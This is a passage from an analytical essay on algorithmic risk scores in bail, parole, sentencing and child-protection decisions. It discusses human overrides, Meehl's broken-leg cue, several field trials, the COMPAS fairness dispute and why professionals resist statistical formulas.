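When a court adopts a tool as advice and then evaluates it, it measures the combined effect of the tool and the judges' overrides. Suppose 16 percent of the people a court releases get into trouble, and a new tool could reduce this to 13 percent without detaining more people. If judges override it as freely and as badly as most of those in the mid-Atlantic city did, the figure may stay near 16 percent. An evaluator will correctly report that introducing the tool achieved nothing, and officials may reasonably conclude that it does not deserve more authority. The tool will then remain advisory, and the next evaluation will produce the same result.

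None of these studies traced such a cycle from start to finish, but parts of it are visible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the whole literature that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Virginia, judges used the score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find it useful. If the judges were setting aside more than half of its recommendations for diversion, they would have had little chance to see its benefits.

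Poor results do not always stop a court from adopting a tool as advice. Dane County did not wait for the results. It planned to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). But weak results do discourage giving a score more than an advisory role.

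A weak result can also mean that the tool is weak, as Danser and colleagues suspect of the PSA in Dane County. An advisory trial cannot easily distinguish a poor tool from a good one that judges misuse. Comparing judges who follow a tool closely with those who don't gives some indication of the tool's quality. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who usually followed their tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with smaller racial disparities and no difference in reoffending. A more direct test would be to let the score decide a random share of cases, perhaps only those at the extremes of risk, and compare the results with cases that judges decided. Few courts would agree to this, because judges would have to give up the final say in the cases assigned to the score.

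## Whether officials catch decisive facts that a score misses

### The broken leg

A man goes to the cinema most Friday nights, so a formula based on his habits predicts that he will go this Friday. His doctor knows that he broke his leg this morning and is therefore unlikely to go. Meehl gave this example in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and psychologists now use the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare fact that a formula leaves out but that decisively changes the forecast in one case. If officials reliably notice such facts, a court that takes away their power to override a score loses those corrections, even if the officials forecast ordinary cases badly.

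Meehl accepted the broken leg as an exception because a doctor can establish the fracture with near certainty, and long experience shows that it keeps people at home, whatever else is true of them. Predicting that someone with a broken leg will stay home requires no disputed psychological theory. Meehl thought that clinicians seldom have facts like this about a patient, so he advised them to overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

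Carl Dorsey's parole examiner could come across both a decisive fact and one that may only seem decisive. If the prison doctor reports that Dorsey is dying and cannot leave his bed, his score of 6 hardly matters, because he is unlikely to steal mail in that condition. The examiner may also notice that he changes the subject when she asks about heroin. She may be misreading him, and even if he is being evasive, she has no figures on how often evasive men fail on parole. Yet during the interview, his evasiveness may seem as telling as the doctor's report.

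### When overrides pay

Suppose a formula makes a yes-or-no forecast in 1,000 cases and gets 700 right. An official who can override it spots decisive facts in 15 of the cases it got wrong. She also overrides the formula in 100 ordinary cases that seem unusual to her, and it had 70 of those right.

| | Cases | Right under the formula | Right after her decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| She follows the formula | 885 | 630 | 630 |
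| She overrides because of a decisive fact | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| She overrides an ordinary case | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **700** | **675** |

The official caught all 15 broken legs but still made the results worse, because only 45 of her 115 overrides were correct. In a yes-or-no forecast, each correct override adds one right answer and each mistaken one removes one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half are correct. With the same 15 decisive facts, she could have made about 37 overrides in ordinary cases before the losses outweighed the gains. If the formula were right in 90 percent of ordinary cases instead of 70, she could have made only 18.

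The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their tool in nearly one case in five. At that rate, an official would override the tool in about 190 of the 1,000 cases here, and she would need to catch at least 55 decisive facts to do better than the tool. If she caught fewer, she would probably not notice, because she would remember the bedridden prisoner while selective labels hid many of her mistaken overrides.

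The one-half rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a child-protection agency considers it nine times as bad to leave a child in danger as to investigate a family needlessly. Overriding recommendations to dismiss reports is then worthwhile if more than one in ten of the children in the overridden cases are in danger, while overriding recommendations to investigate is worthwhile only if more than nine in ten are safe. A sensible threshold would already reflect this weighting, however, so the official still needs information that the formula doesn't use.

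### What people do when a machine is wrong

Researchers could test this directly in a laboratory by planting a few decisive facts among ordinary cases, then counting how many of those facts people missed and how many ordinary cases they wrongly overrode. Most of the experiments reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) look at only one of these two kinds of mistake.

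Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. Pilots in highly automated cockpits, for example, may stop looking for problems that the system has not flagged, and doctors may order needless tests because software recommended them. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make the bias worse, though people seem less prone to it when they know they will have to answer for the decision.

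Other experiments concern algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes. Some participants preferred human judgment despite clear evidence that the formula was more accurate. Some knowingly gave up accuracy for a little control over the result, and in one experiment people overrode highly reliable forecasts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias (deferring too much to a machine) in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle check the truth, and algorithm aversion (deferring too little) in forecasts of behaviour, where some error is unavoidable. Parole and bail decisions depend on forecasts, so if this pattern is general, the greater danger there would be that officials override the score too often, as Meehl feared. But the experiments used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only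 suggestive.

### The Allegheny glitch

A fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study real decisions. For some time after the county introduced the tool, some of its record searches wrongly returned zeros, so call workers saw some incorrect scores. They could still open the records themselves. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made.

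Workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The findings tended to support their choices, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the others. Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that the tool flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all reports flagged for mandatory investigation.

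These results show that the workers did not follow the screen blindly, but are weaker evidence that workers catch what a formula misses. The researchers judged the workers mainly against the tool's own corrected score, and the missing facts were ones the formula normally used but a fault had deleted. Workers who ignored the scores and read the records, as they had for years, would have shown much the same pattern. The workers did not ignore the scores entirely, since the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the tool arrived. Most of the errors were also small, and a family with a mistaken score of 18 might have deserved a 17.

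De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder whether the result would last, because these workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. People hired later might never get into the habit of reading the records.

Judges may catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research from Maryland on sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too lenient.

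### A trial in Colorado

In a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, social workers had information that the formula could not use. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 hotline reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, like Allegheny's, for the risk that a child would be removed from home.

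The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not reflect the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reached the state servers that produced the scores. Decisive facts are most likely to be in the allegation. A child with no history usually gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. The team should not investigate if the caller describes something that is not legally abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history, which usually produces a high score.

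Teams with the score investigated about the same share of families as teams without it, but chose different ones. Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17). Their score on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower.

The evidence for these effects is moderate. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference in the index this large about one time in twenty, and a difference in injuries this large about one time in fifteen. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial but not the index that combines them, and none of the six changes was statistically significant on its own. But all six outcomes fell, and other ways of combining them gave similar results.

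The teams achieved this without following the score, as they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. When teams with the score ordered an investigation, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children, compared with 6 percent for teams without it. In their notes, teams with the score slightly more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the present allegation to the past. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, the teams had less work to do piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those that took at least fifteen minutes to discuss.

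The county could not legally let the score decide by itself, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They used the families whose teams did not have the score. Where the team's decision matched this rule, hospital records showed the outcome. Where the team had investigated a child outside the top 30 percent, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the score. Where the team had dismissed a child in the top 30 percent, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped.

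For realistic values, teams using the score did better than this generous version of the score alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For very large values, the two performed about equally. The teams therefore seem to have at least matched the score, which few of the bail judges did.

Grimon and Mills also considered a compromise in which the teams would keep their discretion but have to investigate the highest-scoring children. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams dismissed, later harm was almost 0.6 of a standard deviation above average when the teams lacked the tool and only 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the tool had apparently found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught, although few children scored this high and the estimate is uncertain.

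### Two counties where higher scores mattered more

In Northampton County, officials seem to have got better results by acting on the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score with the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Some of the fall could be automatic, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report.

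The Northampton supervisors kept their discretion, but the gains there may have come from using the score to identify the children at greatest risk. Those gains are therefore not evidence that the supervisors caught facts the score had missed. In Colorado, the benefit came from decisions that did not correspond to the score, which fits Meehl's exception better.

Allegheny County goes further than either, because its highest scores automatically trigger an investigation unless a supervisor objects. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after the county introduced the tool. Before then, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. The tool narrowed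 this gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, though that estimate is less certain. The gap in investigations shrank most among the highest-scoring reports, by 6 points, or about two thirds.

The default seems to have worked largely by adding investigations of high-risk white families whom workers had been letting go. Many of the workers' earlier exceptions probably did not rest on reassuring facts that the score missed. If they had, the extra investigations should have found little, and courts should have removed no fewer children soon after workers dismissed reports about them. In fact, the share of reports that workers dismissed and that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. Among the highest-scoring reports, more investigations ended without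 a removal, but fewer ended without a confirmed allegation.

Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county, and the study compares different years instead of randomly chosen groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the overall gap in investigations later widened again, although the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

### Why child-protection workers did better than bail judges

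The child-welfare results differ from the court results partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges with a tool acting alone. Most of the child-welfare studies compare workers who had a score with workers who did not, which is an easier test to pass. Only Grimon and Mills's estimate compares workers' performance against that of the score itself, and it finds the two nearly equal.

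The two jobs also differed. The Colorado teams had new information from the call and knew that the score did not include it, so they could use the score for the family's past and their own judgment for the present. Bail judges also had some facts that their score left out, but only the few who beat the tool used them well.

Team discussion may have helped too. A Colorado team had to reach a unanimous decision, so a worker with a hunch about a family had to persuade several colleagues. A bail judge decides alone, often within minutes. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced some disparities more, but the researchers could not detect a difference in harm to children, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. Teams are also not essential for noticing a wrong score. Call workers in Allegheny did so with only a supervisor to approve their recommendations.

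The developers in Colorado also designed the tool with its users. Local officials helped choose its inputs, and workers trained on examples in which relying on the score alone would have misled them. This probably made the score's limits clearer, but nobody compared the tool with one imposed from outside.

These conditions don't guarantee a large benefit. Haim and Vaithianathan (*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States where small teams also screened reports and the score also left out the current allegation. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive response more often. It made no difference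 to higher-risk reports, and the effects faded with time. Vaithianathan has led the development of several tools of this kind, so the two had no obvious reason to understate the tool's benefits. If workers elsewhere also lose interest in a score, the gains from the 17-month Colorado trial may not last either.

### Adding decisive facts to the formula

Once people know that a broken leg matters, they can add it to the checklist. Agencies already have fixed rules for the clearest cases, such as reports of sexual abuse in Pennsylvania and first-degree violent charges in many pretrial courts. These rules don't depend on statistics, because someone who knows the law or medicine can write them before the first case comes up.

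Rare facts are harder to weight statistically. If a fact appears in one report in 5,000, an agency that screens 20,000 reports a year will see it about four times a year. Estimating how much the fact changes the risk could take decades, and by then families and services might have changed.

Common facts are easier to include in a formula than rare ones, and the current allegation is an obvious candidate. The Colorado tool left it out largely because of where the county stored the text of the allegation. A worker could record the main features of each call on a form, or software could extract them from the notes. A simple index of those features might then predict better than the workers' overall impressions, as one did in the early study of social-work interviews. The Colorado trial doesn't show that the teams weighed the facts better than a formula would have, because the teams had a fact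 that the formula lacked.

Grimon and Mills are wary of adding more information to the tool. They suspect that leaving out the allegation kept workers attentive, because the workers knew the score did not account for it. A fuller score might tempt them to stop listening closely to the call. The trial did not include a fuller version, so this is still a guess. It would also justify keeping the score narrow only if people continue to make the decision, since a formula that decided by itself would benefit from including the allegation.

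No checklist can include every unusual event that might happen to a family or a prisoner, and such events may be fairly common taken together even if each is rare. Many facts also have to be found before anyone can record them. A call worker may need to ask who is in the house tonight, or notice that the caller's story is inconsistent. Records can also be wrong, as Allegheny's were, so someone has to be able to recognise a score that makes no sense. Most of this work is collecting and checking facts. People have always had to do this for a formula to work, and they can do it without also having to weigh all the facts in their heads.

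Officials could have a much narrower power to override the score for these reasons than most judges have. An official would have to name the fact, confirm that the score leaves it out, and explain why it is decisive. The examiner could do this for Dorsey's illness but would struggle to do it for his manner. The agency could then count how often such facts turned out to matter, add the useful ones to the formula, and tell officials which kinds of exceptions usually proved wrong. These checks would be easier in child protection than in bail, because hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

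## Aims that a risk score does not measure

An official may overrule a score without disputing its forecast. A judge might accept that a 19-year-old burglar will probably offend again and still think that he doesn't deserve prison. Giving people only the punishment they deserve is an example of what researchers call an omitted payoff, a purpose of the decision that the predicted outcome does not capture. An override that looks like bad forecasting may serve such an aim, in which case a more accurate tool would give the official no reason to change her mind.

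### What sentencing, parole and child protection are for

*Sentencing Factors*, a handout on the federal sentencing statute from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, lists four purposes of a sentence: to reflect the seriousness of the crime and punish it justly, to deter crime, to protect the public from further crimes by the defendant, and to give him any training or treatment he needs. A risk score is mainly relevant to the third. Deterrence, for instance, depends partly on how other people respond to the sentence. The statute doesn't tell judges how much weight to give each purpose.

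New York's parole law sets three tests for release (quoted in a decision published by the New York Courts, 2024). There must be a reasonable probability that the prisoner will not break the law again, his release must be compatible with the welfare of society, and it must not "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". Only the first requires a forecast of his behaviour. A board could agree that an elderly murderer is harmless and still lawfully keep him in prison.

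The board must also consider what a prisoner has done while incarcerated, including study, work and therapy, although good conduct alone does not earn release. It must consider any victim impact statement too, as the New York Court of Appeals noted in *Matter of Costello v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2014). Under the state's parole regulations, reproduced by Justia, victims who speak to a board member are to describe how the crime affected them. Their accounts may convey the harm in detail without helping to predict what the prisoner will do after release.

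Suppose Carl Dorsey spends two years in prison learning to repair engines. The 2002 version of the federal score used only criminal history and age at the offence, so the course could not have improved his score. If such training reduces reoffending, the omission is a flaw in the forecast that a new checklist item could fix. But even if the course made no difference to his risk, a board might want to reward Dorsey because he has earned some credit or to encourage other prisoners to enrol, and better forecasting would not serve either aim.

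In child protection, an investigation can itself do harm. *Sibyl* (2021), a study with call screeners in Colorado, warns that needless investigations can cause parents and children long-term distress and damage a parent's finances, career and social standing. Put roughly, an agency should investigate if:

chance that the child is in danger × harm an investigation would prevent > harm it would do to the family

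A risk score helps estimate a family's risk, but not how an investigation would affect the family. An investigation may help one family with a score of 15 get a childcare place, and may make another with the same score lose the trust of the only relative who helps them. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) describes research in which Allegheny's call screeners relied more on a family's circumstances than on the risk the tool predicted. The screeners were also judging something different from what the tool predicted.

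Other aims do not justify every override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, defendants' age, marital status and employment all helped to predict when judges would be more lenient than the tool. A judge may have been lenient so that a family would not lose its only wage earner. But no lawful aim explains the judges' greater leniency towards white defendants. Bail law leaves less room for other aims, and in the New York bail simulation the algorithm kept its advantage when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' jobs and marriages. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that bail decisions also vary with the preferences of individual judges, even in similar cases. Judges may sincerely hold such personal priorities even when these are not aims set by law.

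### What the recorded outcome leaves out

A tool can also fail to measure an aim that it appears to measure. Agencies want to prevent crime and child abuse, but nobody has a complete record of either, so developers train tools to predict a substitute outcome, such as a new arrest, known as a proxy target.

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 300 of every 1,000 people released from jail commit a crime within two years. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 180 of the 300 offenders there, but only 90 of the 300 in the second. A tool trained on these arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. If its developers test it against the next two years of arrests, it will pass, because the same patrols affect those arrests too. Making it better at predicting arrests would only make its scores reflect the difference in policing more closely. The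 extra arrests also lengthen people's records, which raises their scores the next time they are assessed.

*How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by the human rights data analysis group HRDAG, makes this argument against pretrial tools. It cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80 percent of public defenders thought the tools worsened racial disparities, though the survey is evidence of opinion rather than of the tools' effects. The problem is smaller for missed court dates, which courts record themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use such outcomes because the outcomes depend less on police resources.

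The Allegheny tool's proxy target, court-ordered removal from home, is itself an official decision. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool, argues that this creates a feedback loop. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation gives the agency a chance to find grounds for removal, and a removal then counts as a correct forecast. If the agency dismisses a report about an equally dangerous home, a removal is less likely and the danger may never be recorded. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the decision to investigate can change the outcome the tool predicts, so a dangerous home may instead look safe in the records because an earlier investigation brought the family help.

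Comparisons between tools can have the same weakness. In California, researchers compared the 7 percent of children whom a predictive model rated riskiest with an equal-sized group selected by the state's SDM checklist. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), 75 percent of the model's group later entered foster care, compared with 50 percent of the checklist's, and 33 percent had a confirmed allegation of abuse, compared with 13 percent. The model was clearly better at predicting these outcomes, but both depend on decisions by the child-protection system.

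Hospital records are a more independent check. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that the score strongly predicted harm to children as well as their later involvement with the agency. Removal is therefore an informative proxy for harm, though it doesn't show how much of a family's score comes from danger and how much from the agency's habits.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute over what a score should achieve concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool that Dressel and Farid later compared with online volunteers. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, began with two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old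 who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS scored Borden's risk at 8 out of 10 and Prater's at 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

Two cases are weak evidence, so the reporters obtained two years of the county's scores and matched them to court records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and counts any new arrest within two years, even one for a fairly minor crime, as reoffending.

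| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than black ones to have a low rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the last row, where the rating was about equally reliable for both groups. It called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

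ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete, and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often people with a given rating reoffend. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a bad rating anyway. The two questions are easy to confuse, and in the same reply ProPublica describes the 45 percent as the share of black defendants rated higher-risk whom COMPAS misclassified. By its own figures, that share was 37 percent.

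### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disagreement did not depend on any peculiarity of COMPAS. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

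If two groups reoffend at different rates, but a risk tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each group and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in both, then it must wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in one group than in the other. For example, the tool might miss 40 percent of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
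| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. To satisfy ProPublica, the tool could flag only 50 of the people in Group A who would not reoffend, or 10 percent of them, and still catch the same 300 reoffenders. Then 86 percent of the flagged people in Group A would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in Group B, and a judge would have reason to take a flag more seriously if the defendant came from Group A.

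In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for percentage scores. Their three requirements were calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool predicts perfectly, and it can nearly meet all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds.

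The theorems allow some kinds of equality. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a score can be calibrated in both groups and rank people equally well within each. A court could also get equal error rates from such a score by using a different cut-off for each group, but it would then treat some people with the same score differently.

Greater accuracy also narrows the conflict. If the tool in the example missed only 10 percent of reoffenders and 90 percent of its flags were right, it would flag 10 percent of the people in Group A who would not reoffend and 2.5 percent of those in Group B, shrinking the gap from 30 percentage points to 7.5. No court tool is close to that accurate. The reoffending rates are also based on arrests. If heavier policing explains part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent in Broward County, then a rating that is equally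 reliable about arrests for both groups is less reliable about crime for one of them.

### Can a rule include the other aims?

Defenders of scores reply that judges face the same conflict without anyone seeing it. The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimates. ProPublica could calculate COMPAS's error rates after a public records request, but Arnold, Dobbie and Hull needed new statistical methods and the near-random assignment of cases to study New York's bail judges in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021). They attributed two thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in defendants' risk.

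Judges may also weigh fewer things than they say they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they considered charges, record, work and local ties when setting bail, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best fit the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Both studies concern bail, so they don't show that sentencing judges ignore what a defendant deserves.

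Defenders argue that if other aims matter, the rule should include them with explicit weights. This is straightforward for the two kinds of mistake. If wrongly releasing someone is r times as bad as wrongly keeping him, a board should refuse release when his risk is above 1 / (1 + r). Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the threshold at 28 percent or at about 6 percent. Dorsey's risk was about 21 percent, so the board would release him under the first estimate but not the second. Writing the weight into the rule wouldn't settle which estimate is right, but it would let prisoners and voters see which one the board had chosen.

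Desert, or how much punishment a crime merits, can also be written down, at least roughly. The federal parole grid did this with rows for offence severity, though no row can cover everything that makes one robbery worse than another. Victims' statements are harder to include, because New York would have to decide in advance how many months a victim's suffering should add and whether a prisoner whose victim has forgiven him should leave sooner.

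Some kinds of mercy are easy to write into a rule. Virginia's judges spared many young defendants whom the tool rated as risky, and a rule could do this openly by keeping the forecast and raising the cut-off for anyone under 23. The rule would also treat black and white defendants with the same score equally. But a judge may want to spare a woman who stole to pay for her brother's funeral, and nobody could list every such reason in advance. A rule could allow exceptions for unforeseen reasons, but a person would have to decide when to make them.

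Remorse is the hardest of the three. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say a judge can see remorse and a tool cannot. But they also list demeanour among the cues that mislead judges, and a judge sees remorse largely through demeanour. An examiner could rate Dorsey's remorse from 1 to 5, and a rule could take months off his time in prison for a high rating. The rule would give remorse a consistent weight, but the examiner would still have to judge whether he was sincere. If the board instead gave credit for something a clerk could check, such as a letter of apology, prisoners would soon write one whether or not they felt remorse.

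Writing aims into a rule also gives power to whoever writes it. The Allegheny tool scores each child separately, but the screener sees only the highest score or a single label for the whole household. In the ACLU audit's hypothetical example, a report concerns a 5-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings score 10 and 18. The family goes into the high-risk protocol because of the oldest child's score. Under this policy, 33 percent of Black households were labeled high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The county's reason for the policy is that staff had to assess every child in a report even before the tool existed. But the policy affects which families are investigated, and the audit criticizes the tool's designers for making choices like this without meaningful democratic oversight.

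A bad choice in a rule also affects everyone the rule covers. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes a rigid bail schedule that tied release on misdemeanour charges to the ability to pay and kept many poor defendants in jail. But outsiders can find and challenge a choice in a written rule, as the ACLU did once the county had given it the tool's weights, whereas nobody can request the weights a judge uses.

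### Which objections accuracy could answer

If a tool could predict every arrest perfectly, ProPublica's objection to unequal errors would disappear, because there would be no errors. The objection that arrests reflect policing would remain until someone found a better record of crime. People would also still disagree about how much punishment a burglar deserves, whether a prisoner who takes courses should be released earlier, and how much intrusion a family should have to accept for a child's safety. These disagreements matter most in sentencing and parole, where decisions legally depend on more than a forecast. They matter least in bail, where the judges' only legal task was prediction and many did it less accurately than a score.

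Aims other than predicting risk give officials a reason to keep making the decision, but not to keep making the forecast themselves. A sentencing judge could accept a tool's estimate of risk and use her own judgment only for desert and mercy. The federal parole system came fairly close to this, since examiners had to give written reasons for setting a score aside and the parole grid rated the severity of the offense separately. In most courts that use a score today, a judge who thinks a defendant deserves leniency can say so, but she can also simply replace the tool's estimate of his risk with her own.

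## Why professionals and the public resist formulas

A sentencing judge could decide questions of mercy herself and leave the estimate of risk to a formula, but few professionals have been willing to give up even the estimate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl believed that only a minority of practitioners accepted the case for formulas, and they listed six causes of the resistance. Meehl had already suggested some explanations in a 1986 essay on the reception of his book.

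### Six suspected causes

The first cause of professionals' resistance was fear of losing work. Suppose a court has 20 social workers writing sentencing reports and learns that two of them, with a formula and an expert supervisor, could advise judges as well as all 20 do now. The other 18 would have a motive to doubt the formula. The second cause was pride. Senior partners in a law firm would be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict appeal rulings as well as they do, even if the partners' jobs were safe. Many professionals are also attached to theories of behaviour and resist a plain table that uses no theory, even though it can predict better than they do.

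Some people feel that a formula dehumanises those it scores, and some dislike the idea of a machine beating a person at any mental task. But Grove and Meehl thought the biggest cause of resistance was probably poor education. Many psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers did not know that anyone had compared formulas with human judgment.

These were guesses about motives, and Grove and Meehl offered them only after replying to 17 objections on their merits. Several of those objections depend on holding formulas to a standard that nobody applies to professionals. A clinic may reject a formula because researchers tested it on patients elsewhere, even though nobody has tested the clinic's own staff. Some clinicians say the studies involved clinicians less able than themselves. Grove and Meehl reply that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician who has never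 kept a record of his forecasts has little reason to think he is one of them.

Their answer to the charge of dehumanisation is less complete. They point out that a doctor can be kind to a patient while choosing penicillin because studies favour it, and that choosing a worse method because it feels warmer puts the doctor's own feelings first. This argument works when the forecast is for the patient's benefit, but a parole board's forecast mainly protects other people, and a more accurate one might keep Carl Dorsey in prison. He could reasonably care about how the board treats him as well as how often it is right.

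### Group rates and individual people

Many people object that you can't infer anything about an individual from statistics about a group. Recht quotes a 1942 version of this objection by the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport thought that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it is a serious mistake to conclude that a particular delinquent boy from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. He argued that the boy is either certain to offend again or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in the boy's life could say which.

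Allport may have been right about the boy, but nobody knows all the causes, and even the Fragile Families teams, with thousands of facts about each child, predicted poorly. So when Dorsey's parole examiner concludes that he will fail, she is drawing on past cases, as Bradford Hill said doctors do, but on a smaller set that she remembers.

Grove and Meehl imagine a captive who is forced to play Russian roulette and may choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single bullet and the other with five. He will pull the trigger only once, and he will either live or die, but he would be foolish to say that the odds don't matter in his case.

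It is still difficult to choose which group's rate to apply to a person. Grove and Meehl use Meehl as an example. At 75, he had the death rate of white men his age. Adding his damaged heart valve raised the figure, and adding his daily five-mile walk lowered it. Each rate was correct for its group. Similarly, 79 percent of prisoners in Dorsey's score band succeeded on parole, but the rate might differ among former heroin users, or among men with one prison term who have finished school.

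A narrower group resembles Dorsey more closely but contains fewer people, so its rate is less reliable. Grove and Meehl concede that no simple rule determines how narrow the group should be. The examiner has the same problem, because she must decide which earlier prisoners Dorsey resembles, and nobody can check how she decides.

Some people may object to formulas on moral grounds, believing it is unfair to keep a man in prison because of what other men did. More accurate forecasts would not address this objection. But it applies to any decision based on predicted risk, including one based on an examiner's impression.

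### Losing confidence after a mistake

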